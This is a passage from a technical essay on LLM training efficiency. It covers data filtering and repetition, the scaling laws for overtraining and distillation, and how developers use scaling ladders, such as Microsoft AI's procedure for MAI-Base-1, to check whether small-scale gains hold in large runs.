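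Goyal and colleagues then split the pool into bands of quality and measured how quickly each became less useful with repetition. The best band was far more useful at first, but after four epochs the model learned less from another pass through it than from a first pass through the worst band they tested. They used these measurements to predict what share of the pool to keep. For one image-classification test, the best choice was the top 10 percent in runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20 percent up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that.

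These crossovers depend on the length of the run relative to the size of the pool, not on compute itself. A developer who collects ten times more data can train ten times longer before the filtered subset loses the same share of its value to repetition. The crossover may come even later for CLIP models, because they learn by comparing each image with many captions, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool size.

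### Raw web text against five filters

Mohri and colleagues ran the corresponding test on language models. Their result for raw web text was the opening section's example of a multiplier that crosses 1. Nobody outside the largest laboratories can train on all of Common Crawl, so the team drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of it. They then trained models of several sizes for many epochs on each version, tuning the training length and weight decay.

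Models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the raw sample than on any of the filtered ones, provided they trained for long enough. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on raw text. Models with 15 million parameters still did worse on raw text than on text from the four looser filters after 100 billion tokens, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Raw text therefore overtook filtered text only with both a larger model and a longer run.

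The small sample favours raw text because filtering it leaves very little data. The strictest filter, a version of the DCLM-Baseline pipeline, left about 14 million tokens, far too few for a billion-parameter model. To check this effect, Mohri and colleagues used 100 million tokens from that filter instead, and a large enough model still did better on raw text.

Raw text took more epochs to overtake filtered text when the sample was larger. In one experiment, a billion-parameter model was trained either on raw text or on the 13 percent of it that the RefinedWeb filtering rules keep. The model needed about one epoch of raw text with the 670-million-token sample, three with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion to beat the best loss it reached on the filtered text after any amount of training. A model with 80 million parameters never beat its best filtered-text loss on the largest sample.

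From these crossovers, they estimated that raw text would win for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens at about 10^30 FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times their figure for current frontier pre-training. They made the estimate twice, once assuming 600 tokens per parameter and once assuming four epochs. The two results agree closely, but the assumptions describe very different runs. By the 6ND rule, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that reads the pool about 40 times, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters that reads it four times. Both estimates also extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. However, the crossover could come earlier in a comparison at equal compute, because this test requires raw text to beat the best that filtered text can achieve at any training length.

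### Do large models need less protection from bad text?

Repetition may not be the only reason for the crossover. Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with their words in random order to the raw sample. This hurt the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, even when they outnumbered ordinary pages several times over. A scrambled page about France still contains the word "Paris", and a large model can apparently learn from that information without confusing the page with normal prose. Mohri and colleagues proved, in a simplified linear model, that a network with enough capacity can handle several unrelated kinds of data without interference, while a smaller one has to sacrifice some of them.

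This tolerance should not extend to text that looks normal but is false. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach a model of any size the wrong answer. When they searched Common Crawl for such pages on four exam subjects, using a language model as the judge, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

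A test without repeated data would separate the two explanations, and two groups have tried one, with conflicting results. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked the documents in a web dataset by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent. No model trained on any document twice. The best share to keep still rose from 3 percent at 10^20 FLOPs to 30 percent at 10^23. Under their fitted rule, in which the best share grows with compute C as C^0.25, not filtering would be best somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs, less than current frontier runs use.

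*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments with a quality classifier, which showed no clear trend in the best threshold after allowing for noise. It suggests that Mizrahi and colleagues found otherwise because they relied on extrapolation. The two studies also ranked documents differently, and a ranking built around benchmark questions may run out of relevant text sooner. For now, repetition is the better-supported reason to expect filtering gains to shrink.

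### Gains that have not shrunk so far

The best evidence for strict filtering comes from *DataComp-LM*, whose standard tests run from 2×10^19 to 1.1×10^22 FLOPs. Its main measure is the average score on 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0. At 2.4×10^20 FLOPs, adding the classifier to the RefinedWeb rules raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2. At 5.7×10^21, a model trained on classifier-filtered text scored 41.0, compared with 36.9 for one trained on the original RefinedWeb dataset. The gain in points was therefore larger with 24 times the compute. Stricter filtering also scored higher, with 41.0 for keeping the top 10 percent of pages, 39.8 for the top 15 percent and 38.7 for the top 20 percent. When Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at several scales, the results for 1.4-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with those for 6.9-billion-parameter models.

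However, these tests could not have detected the effect of repetition, because the pool grew with the run. At every scale, the model trained on about 1.75 percent as many tokens as the pool contained, and the full filter keeps about 1.6 percent of the pool, so each model read its filtered text roughly once. The same is true of the largest run, which used 2.6 trillion tokens from a dataset of 4.1 trillion. *TBDFiltering* (2026) also reports that filtered text outperformed a random selection in Gemma 3 models of various sizes, but each model trained on only 172 billion tokens.

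An experiment published in September 2026 compared the gains from better data with the gains from better model recipes. It used one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, made up of pages recommended by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, selected by a trained classifier. Scores came from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOPs, the largest budget, the compute multiplier of the newest over the oldest was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes. The two kinds of gain hardly depended on each other. At about 3×10^18 FLOPs, adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, although each combination was run only once.

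The experimenters doubt that this balance holds in large runs. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from carefully chosen text, while a large model may do better with everything that is even slightly useful. Strict filtering would also make frontier runs repeat their data dozens of times. The experimenters also think that many newer recipes are valuable mainly because they keep large runs stable and affordable, which a small test can't measure. The set-up supports their caution, because at 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOPs uses about 6 billion tokens, less than the 9 billion in OpenWebText, so even the smallest collection would not run out. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a later and more varied collection with scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with everyday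 multiple-choice questions.

### How long a run can filtered text supply?

Strict filtering can remain worthwhile in quite large runs, even if looser filtering works better in still larger ones. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. A run of that length on DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, would take about four epochs and, by the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, be as useful as training on 14 trillion fresh tokens. By Chai and Xiong's measurements, the average repeated token would become half as useful as a fresh one somewhere between 15 and 40 trillion training tokens, depending on the number of tokens per parameter.

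Outsiders can't tell whether the largest developers loosen their filters as their runs grow. Mohri and colleagues describe filtering as the standard approach, but Li and colleagues complained in 2024 that even developers who release their models publish only coarse descriptions of the training text. A developer who picks a filter from small runs may also miss the problem, because, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out, small runs repeat scarce text less often than the final run will.

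Developers can also add other data to a filtered collection or repeat its best documents. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the text with Python code and saw no decline on language tasks, so adding code can double the supply of training data. They recommend filtering only noisy collections. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) set the number of repeats separately for each document, so that the best ones appear more often. According to Mohri and colleagues, that work shows that repeating good text can beat using a looser filter at low compute, but it did not test high compute.

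Synthetic text could have a larger effect. If a language model rewrote the 1 trillion filtered tokens in the worked example into four new versions, and each version was as useful as fresh text, the run of 15 trillion tokens would need only three epochs. It would then lose about 4 percent of its value to repetition instead of a third. But rewriting adds no new facts, so each version is probably less useful than fresh text. Mohri and colleagues did not test synthetic text, but they expect it to push the crossover to higher compute if raw pages help by supplying information. If raw pages mainly help by keeping a model from memorizing its training text, they think synthetic text may be the better choice.

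## Why are the gains from distillation and overtraining concentrated in small models?

Overtraining and distillation both make a model better than its size would suggest. Overtraining requires far more text than a compute-optimal run, and distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. Developers usually have neither enough text nor a stronger model to do this for their largest model. Overtraining also uses more training compute to reach a given performance, in exchange for a model that takes less compute to run.

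### A small model trained for longer

The Hoffmann law, introduced earlier with Chinchilla, predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D. The table uses the law to compare a 1-billion-parameter model with the compute-optimal model that would reach the same loss.

| Tokens per parameter | Loss | Training compute (FLOPs) | Size of the compute-optimal model | Its training compute | Multiplier |
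|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.58 | 1.2×10^20 | 0.69 billion | 1.15×10^20 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 2.33 | 1.2×10^21 | 1.9 billion | 1.04×10^21 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 2.19 | 1.2×10^22 | 3.7 billion | 4.8×10^21 | 0.40 |

At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the small model matches one with 3.7 billion parameters but takes 2.5 times as much compute to train. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the small model needs 73 percent less compute per input or output token. That saving offsets the extra training compute once the model has processed about 1.3 trillion tokens for users.

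Under this law, a model half the compute-optimal size needs 2.4 times the data and 21 percent more training compute to reach the same loss, at every scale. The smaller model uses less total compute, counting both training and inference, once users have run about 1.25 times as many tokens through it as the compute-optimal model would have trained on. That threshold is about 35 billion tokens for the model with 0.69 billion parameters in the table, and about 150 trillion for a compute-optimal run of 5×10^26 FLOPs, the frontier budget cited earlier. Overtraining therefore starts to save compute after much less use when the model is small.

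The law also limits how far a model can shrink. Below about a tenth of the compute-optimal size, no amount of data lets a model match the compute-optimal model's loss, because the loss due to limited size is already too high.

### Tests of longer training

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, extended the scaling law to include the cost of running a model. They looked for the model size and training length that minimize

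6·N·D + 2·N·D_use

for a given loss, where D_use is the number of tokens the model will process after training. In one of their examples, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer reaches the same loss and lowers the total compute by 17 percent.

The saving in money can be much larger than the saving in FLOPs, because chips often run at about half their maximum speed during training but may run at only 1 percent of it when generating text. For a 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues calculate that the standard Chinchilla recipe uses only 1.3 percent more FLOPs than the alternative that uses the fewest, but costs 36 percent more than the cheapest one.

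They also trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling. Loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for each fixed ratio between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter, which suggests that overtraining has a roughly constant compute multiplier below 1.

However, very long training helped less than laws fitted to shorter runs predict. Sardana and colleagues' coefficients from runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter imply that a 1-billion-parameter model's loss falls by about 0.54 between 20 and 2,000 tokens per parameter, but their coefficients from all the runs imply a fall of only 0.31. The table above uses the Hoffmann law, which also comes mostly from shorter runs, so it probably understates the training compute that heavy overtraining requires.

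Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters for the other founding analysis, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter, from experiments that used 300 times less compute. A developer can therefore forecast the result of overtraining from small runs, at least in this range, as long as the fit includes runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters.

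Overtraining is now common even for a developer's main model. Microsoft AI typically uses 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter in its main runs because it wants relatively compact models for heavy use. It trained its 2026 model on about 860 tokens per active parameter in the main phase, at least four times the optimal ratio for that model's architecture. Microsoft AI runs most of its architecture tests near the optimal ratio, so these tests do not directly show whether a gain persists with overtraining.

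### Harm to later fine-tuning

A lower pre-training loss does not always lead to a better finished model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Each version was fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of science questions.

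The versions all came from one run, so they were saved at different learning rates, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate models with 15 million to 90 million parameters and lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. When they added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights, the loss rose more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Lower learning rates reduced the harm but could limit how much a model learned from fine-tuning.

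Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it is unclear whether larger models are less susceptible or these had not been trained for long enough. Either way, the risk is greatest for small models trained on very many tokens per parameter, where overtraining otherwise looks most attractive.

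### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the output of a stronger one (the teacher). Ordinary training tells the student only which token came next in the text. A teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, known as a soft target. After "She poured herself a cup of", the text might continue with "tea", while the teacher might give 50 percent to "coffee", 35 percent to "tea" and small probabilities to other drinks. The student learns about all of these continuations from a single example. Its loss for that token is

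−Σ p(a)·log q(a),

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how much this helps. Their students and teachers had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They first fitted a law for ordinary training:

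L_0 = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452.

From 697 distillation results, they then fitted a law for the student's loss. With the published coefficients filled in, it is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−2.55) · (1 + (L_T/(1.315·L_0))^11.1)^(−47) · (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764.

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and L_0 is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training. The teacher's size and training length matter only through its loss. Both laws fit the measurements to within about 1 percent.

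A better teacher lowers the L_T term but increases the rest of the formula, because the student can't imitate the teacher as closely. Beyond some point, a stronger teacher therefore produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and observed it in their experiments.

For a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens, the law predicts that the best teacher has a loss of about 2.2. A model with roughly 2.4 billion parameters reaches that loss when trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With that teacher, the student's loss would be 2.45, compared with 2.48 from ordinary training. With a 7.75-billion-parameter teacher, whose loss is 2.0, the student would reach only 2.47. These differences are no larger than the law's typical error, so the best teacher's exact loss is uncertain.

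Busbridge and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model how the capacity gap can arise. In this model, some of the teacher's limited capacity goes to patterns that the student can't represent, which leaves less for patterns that the student can represent.

### Counting the teacher's compute

The multiplier for distillation depends heavily on whether it includes the teacher's compute. The table applies the two fitted laws to a 1-billion-parameter student and a 7.75-billion-parameter teacher trained on 155 billion tokens. Each multiplier is the compute ordinary training would need to bring a model of the student's size to the same loss, divided by the compute spent on distillation.

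| Student's training tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, distillation | Multiplier, student's training only | Including the teacher's predictions | Including the teacher's training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.28 | 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 200 billion | 2.20 | 2.18 | 1.7 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 2 trillion | 2.13 | 2.13 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

These rough calculations use the 6ND rule and two operations per parameter for each prediction. If the teacher's compute is not counted, distillation starts with a multiplier of almost 3, which falls towards 1 as the student trains longer. Ordinary training catches up between 2 and 3 trillion tokens, or at about 1.5×10^22 FLOPs. The two loss curves are so close by then that a 1 percent error could move this point substantially.

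A developer who already has the teacher still has to run it. In the table, producing the teacher's predictions takes 2.6 times as much compute as training the student, which more than cancels the gain. A smaller, overtrained teacher is a better choice. Under the law for ordinary training, a model with 2 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.03 after 2 trillion tokens, almost as low as the larger teacher's. Using this model to train the student on 20 billion tokens gives a multiplier of about 1.7, including the compute for its predictions.

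The developer could also store the predictions and reuse them for several students, but Busbridge and colleagues estimate that storing full predictions for 2 trillion tokens would take about 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11. Combining those shortened predictions with ordinary training brought the student's loss to within 0.01 of the loss from full distillation.

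Busbridge and colleagues find that if the compute budget also includes the teacher's training and there is only one student, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation, even with the best choice of teacher. The result changes if many students share the teacher. In the 20-billion-token example, the stored predictions would have to serve more than 30 such students to save as much compute as the teacher's training used. If the developer would have built the teacher anyway, to offer as a product, its training requires no extra compute.

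Published results from real models are mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite the Gemma, Minitron and Apple model families, in which distillation beat ordinary pre-training, and one report that it did worse.

### Why the largest model gains less

Distillation can also help larger students. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the teacher is well chosen and its compute isn't counted, ordinary training needs more compute to catch up with distillation for larger students. Larger models keep learning from additional data for longer, so a good teacher can speed up their training for longer.

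Distillation is harder to apply to large models because good enough teachers are harder to find. Busbridge and colleagues trained students at 20 tokens per parameter, using teachers trained with 3×10^19 to 10^21 FLOPs. For the student with 198 million parameters, every teacher improved on ordinary training. For the student with 1.82 billion parameters, only the teachers trained with 10^21 FLOPs improved on it. Training that larger student took about 4×10^20 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, so teachers trained with less compute than the student did not help it. A developer's largest model has the same problem, because every available teacher was trained with less compute.

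In the experiments, a student outperformed its teacher when it was larger than the teacher and had enough compute, but with much longer training its loss rose again towards the teacher's. The fitted law cannot predict a student loss below the teacher's, because it only adds positive terms to the teacher's loss. Beating a weak teacher is easier than beating ordinary training with the same compute.

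For overtraining, the limit on the largest models is the supply of text. Under the Hoffmann law, a compute-optimal run of 5×10^26 FLOPs would train a model of about 680 billion parameters on 120 trillion tokens. A model half that size would need almost 300 trillion tokens to match it, more than the 240 trillion in the unfiltered web collection behind DataComp-LM. This estimate extrapolates the law far beyond the data it was fitted to, and developers can repeat text or use other sources. Still, a run that already needs most of the available text leaves little room for overtraining, while a 1-billion-parameter model needs only 2 trillion tokens even at 2,000 tokens per parameter.

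Several methods might give the largest model a useful teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same design and size. The scaling law gives little reason to expect a gain from this in pre-training. If the 1-billion-parameter student in the table learned from a teacher with the same loss of 2.37, its predicted loss would be 2.40, slightly worse than with ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues also cite a theoretical study by Ildiz and colleagues (2024). In that study, distillation from a weaker model can beat training on the true answers with the same amount of data, but it does not make loss fall faster as the amount of data grows.

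A more promising method is to train a model on output it produced when given more time to work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes distillation from more "thinking" time to less. A model may solve a problem after one long attempt or many attempts, then train to reach the answer more directly. The stronger teacher is the same model with more compute per problem, so this could work at any size. But the calculation of the multiplier should count the compute used for all the attempts.

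A teacher can also write or rewrite text that another model uses as ordinary training data. Busbridge and colleagues expect their main findings to apply to this form of distillation, but they did not test it. Microsoft AI uses no text generated by language models in pre-training, arguing that abilities copied from another model are harder to steer and less robust. It does use self-distillation during reinforcement learning.

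Busbridge and colleagues also suggest distilling only at the start of training, then switching to ordinary text. In principle, a developer could use last year's model to speed up the early part of a larger run, while the new model is still weaker than the old one. They left this for future work, so the multiplier for a large run is unknown.

### Small models that match last year's large ones

A new small model often performs as well as a much larger one from a year or two before. Overtraining can produce this result with no new method, so it doesn't prove that training has become more efficient. In the first table, a 1-billion-parameter model matches one with 3.7 billion, but it took 2.5 times as much compute to train. Someone who compared only their sizes would mistake this for an almost fourfold improvement.

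Comparing models of similar size from different years can mislead in the same way. Meta trained the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. By the 6ND rule, the newer model used about 17 times as much training compute, so better methods and data explain only part of the improvement. Sardana and colleagues also warn of the opposite error. Standard scaling laws exaggerate the benefit of very long training, so using them to explain the improvement would attribute too much of it to the extra tokens and too little to everything else.

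Distillation is harder to detect because the extra compute goes into a different model. Suppose a developer trains a 1-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens every year. In the first year, the teacher has 2.4 billion parameters and the student's loss is 2.32. In the second year, the developer uses ten times as much compute to train a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters, and the student's loss falls to 2.28. The student's compute multiplier over ordinary training, not counting the teacher's compute, rises from 1.8 to 2.9. The method and the student's own training compute haven't changed, so all of the apparent progress comes from the larger teacher.

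*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them reach a quality that once required a bigger model. The explanation is plausible, but the essay, whose author says he is not an expert, does not measure how much of the fall comes from distillation. Overtraining and real improvements in architecture and data would also lower running costs.

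The essay's example of Nanochat, a small open model, shows how many causes can combine to make training cheaper. Nanochat matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. The essay suggests that this drop could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but if they are roughly right, better learning algorithms account for a small part of the drop.

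Users benefit from cheaper small models regardless of what made them cheaper. A forecast of the largest models depends on whether a new recipe still saves compute over the old one when neither uses a stronger teacher, or when the teacher's compute is included in the total. Both runs should also use the ratio of training tokens to parameters planned for the large model.

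## How do developers test whether a small-scale gain will hold in a large run?

Developers train several sizes of model with and without a proposed change, then check whether the compute multiplier holds up as the models grow. This series is called a scaling ladder, and each size is a rung.

### Microsoft AI's ladder

Microsoft AI described its procedure in June 2026, in its report on MAI-Thinking-1. The underlying base model is called MAI-Base-1. The steps are:

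1. Choose the number of layers, n, which fixes the rest of the architecture. The width is n × 256/3, the number of attention heads is n rounded up to a multiple of 16, and the other dimensions follow from the width.
2. Train several sizes on the same number of tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 for tests of architecture.
3. Fit a scaling law, f(C), to the losses of the current recipe, which serves as the baseline.
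4. For each run with the proposed change, convert its loss L′ and compute C′ into a multiplier, f^(−1)(L′)/C′.
5. Adopt the change only if the gain persists as compute increases. The improved recipe then becomes the baseline for the next test.

With 30 layers, the rule gives a model 2,560 units wide with 2.6 billion active parameters. Because the number of layers fixes the rest of the architecture, researchers can't choose a more favourable shape at one size than at another and mistake the effect for a trend in the multiplier. Updating the baseline after each adopted change keeps overlapping gains from being counted twice, because every new idea has to improve on a recipe that already contains the earlier ones.

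The baseline's own runs don't lie exactly on its fitted curve, so their multipliers scatter around 1. This scatter is a minimum estimate of the noise in every other multiplier on the ladder.

The loss in step 4 is a weighted average over nearly 40 sets of held-out text. Code counts for 50 percent, science and engineering for 17.5, mathematics for 17.5, general knowledge for 10 and multilingual text for 5. A developer who weighted these subjects differently could run the same experiments and adopt different changes.

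Ladder results can also lead developers to depart from convention. They rarely use much dropout in large language models, but Microsoft AI found that a rate of 15 percent improved its ladder results and used that rate in the final run.

To test a new data source, Microsoft AI first makes it half of the training mix to see which abilities it affects. It then tests the source in the full mix on the ladder. The small models train on only part of each source, so that they repeat text about as often as the final model will. Xin describes a stricter version, called source scaling, from the protocol for Microsoft's next model, MAI-Base-2. It keeps each source's number of repetitions the same on every rung. That protocol also tunes learning rate and weight decay together. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft announced in October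 2026 that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, which has 80 billion active parameters.

### The distance still to cross

The table uses the 6ND rule to compare the training compute of two rungs with that of MAI-Base-1's main training phase. It assumes the rungs trained on 100 tokens per active parameter.

| Run | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOPs) |
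|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer rung | 365 million | 36.5 billion | 100 | 8.0×10^19 |
| 30-layer rung | 2.6 billion | 260 billion | 100 | 4.1×10^21 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion | 865 | 6.2×10^24 |

The final run took about 1,540 times as much compute as the 30-layer rung, while the two rungs differ by a factor of only 51. With 200 tokens per parameter on the ladder, the final run would have taken about 770 times as much compute as the 30-layer rung.

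Such a ladder can leave the multiplier in the final run uncertain even when every rung shows the same gain. Suppose a change has a measured multiplier of 1.2 on each of the four rungs from 12 to 30 layers, and each measurement has an independent error of about 5 percent. If the multiplier follows a power law in compute, the 95 percent interval is 1.11 to 1.30 at the top rung but 0.89 to 1.62 at the final run's budget, so the change could turn out to be a loss.

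Adding the 36-layer and 42-layer rungs, which have 4.0 and 6.1 billion active parameters, would narrow the interval for the final run to between 1.01 and 1.42. Those two runs would take about 0.5 percent of the final run's compute, compared with 0.1 percent for the first four together. Developers can use that much compute to test each of a few important changes, but not each of hundreds of ideas.

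The interval also leaves out the difference in tokens per parameter. The gap of 1,540 is the product of a factor of 178 from scaling up at a constant ratio and a factor of 8.6 from training on more tokens per parameter. A ladder at 100 tokens per parameter provides no evidence about the second factor, and the multiplier may respond differently to it than to the first. In one of the optimizer studies, Muon's multiplier shrank with model size but grew with longer training. A developer could check for this by training the two smallest rungs at 865 tokens per parameter, which would take slightly less compute than training the 30-layer rung at 100.

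### Choosing data with small models

*DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), is the best test of whether developers can pick the right option using small models. They point out that developers usually validate a prediction method by training one large model with the option they chose, which doesn't show whether a rejected option would have done better. To find out, they trained models on all 25 candidate datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models.

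Each model was set to train on 100 tokens per parameter, but most of the second and third runs below the largest size stopped a quarter of the way through. For every pair of datasets, Magnusson and colleagues then checked whether the dataset that gave small models the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests also did so for 1-billion-parameter models.

Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right dataset in about 80 percent of pairs. That is a good result for models that use about a forty-fourth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter models. But 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so roughly 60 of the choices were wrong. Some of those errors probably matter little, because the measure counts all wrong choices equally, even those between two nearly equal datasets. The target ranking is also noisy. Even at the largest size, scores on most tests varied between seeds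 with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some datasets.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several sizes and extrapolating it. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. This is surprising, because a scaling law can predict a crossover, unlike a ranking at one size. Noise is the likely reason, since extrapolating a fitted curve can turn a small error in each run into a large error at the target size.

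Despite that result, ladders can still be useful for much larger runs. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters increases compute 44-fold, and a slowly changing multiplier changes little over that range. Over a 1,540-fold increase, wrongly assuming that the curves are parallel causes a larger error. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the fitted trends cross, though they found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

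The choice of test also affects how well small models predict. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave reliable rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the target, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave useful rankings only with close to the target's full compute. Two programming tests were too hard for the small models, whose scores barely distinguished the datasets. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured how much probability the small models gave to correct answers, they could predict about 80 percent of the choices between datasets on those tests. Using this measure did not help on two mathematics tests.

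### A data mix that fell behind

Microsoft AI saw a reversal at much larger scale while developing an earlier generation of its models. It compared two mixes of the same training sources, one about half code and the other with much more science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). With 5 billion active parameters, the STEM-heavy mix gave a lower loss on held-out STEM text, as expected. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, for about 20 trillion tokens. The STEM-heavy mix led at first, but the code-heavy mix overtook it midway through training and finished with a lower loss, even on STEM text.

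Microsoft AI suspects the cause is two sources with high-quality STEM content but many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8 percent of the STEM-heavy mix and 0.3 percent of the other mix. Near-duplicates act much like repeated text, so this explanation fits the evidence on data filtering, but Microsoft AI does not report testing it by removing the two sources.

If both sizes trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, the larger models used only about 21 times the compute of the smaller ones. A reversal can therefore occur over a much smaller increase in compute than the one between a typical ladder and a final run. Finding this reversal took two large runs, which together used about 5.5×10^24 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, almost 90 percent of the compute later used for the main phase of MAI-Base-1.

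For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI paid more attention to how each mix scaled. It used several thousand small models to search for good mixes and limited every dataset to eight repetitions. It then trained the most promising mixes with about 2.8 times the compute used in the search, and the same mix was still the best. This result is reassuring, but the increase in compute was small, and the earlier reversal might not have shown up in such a test.

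### Predicting scores instead of loss

Some developers also use a ladder to predict scores on tasks. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, do this in two steps. They first predict the model's loss on the correct answers from its size and its number of training tokens. Then they convert that loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

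accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L_0))) + b.

Here b and a + b are the two ends of the range of scores, L_0 is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the direction and steepness of the curve. The first step can use information even from runs whose scores are still close to chance.

Bhagia and colleagues used small models to predict the results of two larger ones, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The small models took about 1 percent of the compute used for the larger two. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores.

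A prediction with an error of 2 points is accurate enough for planning a run and noticing if something has gone wrong. The error may be too large for choosing between two recipes, which may differ by less than that. Errors shared by both predictions would cancel, but when Magnusson and colleagues used a simplified version of this two-step method to choose between datasets, it did no better than ranking them at one size.

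### Making small models unstable on purpose

Fixes for failures of large models rarely show their value in a series of small training runs. However, in *Small-Scale Proxies for Large-Scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two problems known from large runs by training small transformers at unusually high learning rates.

In one instability, the raw scores that attention uses to compare tokens grow very large, so attention puts almost all its weight on a few tokens and training can diverge. In the other, the scores for the next token drift away from the probabilities they are meant to represent. Fixes that developers had already used in large models also worked in the small ones. One fix, which MAI-Base-1 includes, normalizes the vectors that attention compares.

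Developers therefore need to test at a range of learning rates, not just the best one. If a fix for instability leaves the lowest loss unchanged but lets a model train well at ten times the learning rate, it may be valuable in a large run even though its multiplier in the small run is 1. Wortsman and colleagues also showed that developers can sometimes predict an instability by tracking how the magnitudes of a network's internal values and gradients change with model size.

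Other problems grow with depth. Microsoft AI found that at the start of training, attention averages the preceding tokens and makes their representations too similar. The router in a mixture-of-experts layer then sends too many tokens to the same experts, and the imbalance gets worse in deeper layers. Setting attention's output to zero at the start solved the problem and measurably improved efficiency. Developers might detect such an effect with a ladder whose rungs add layers, but could miss it with one that only adds width. Neither approach helps with a failure that nobody knows how to provoke in a small model.

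### Ceilings and speed in reinforcement learning

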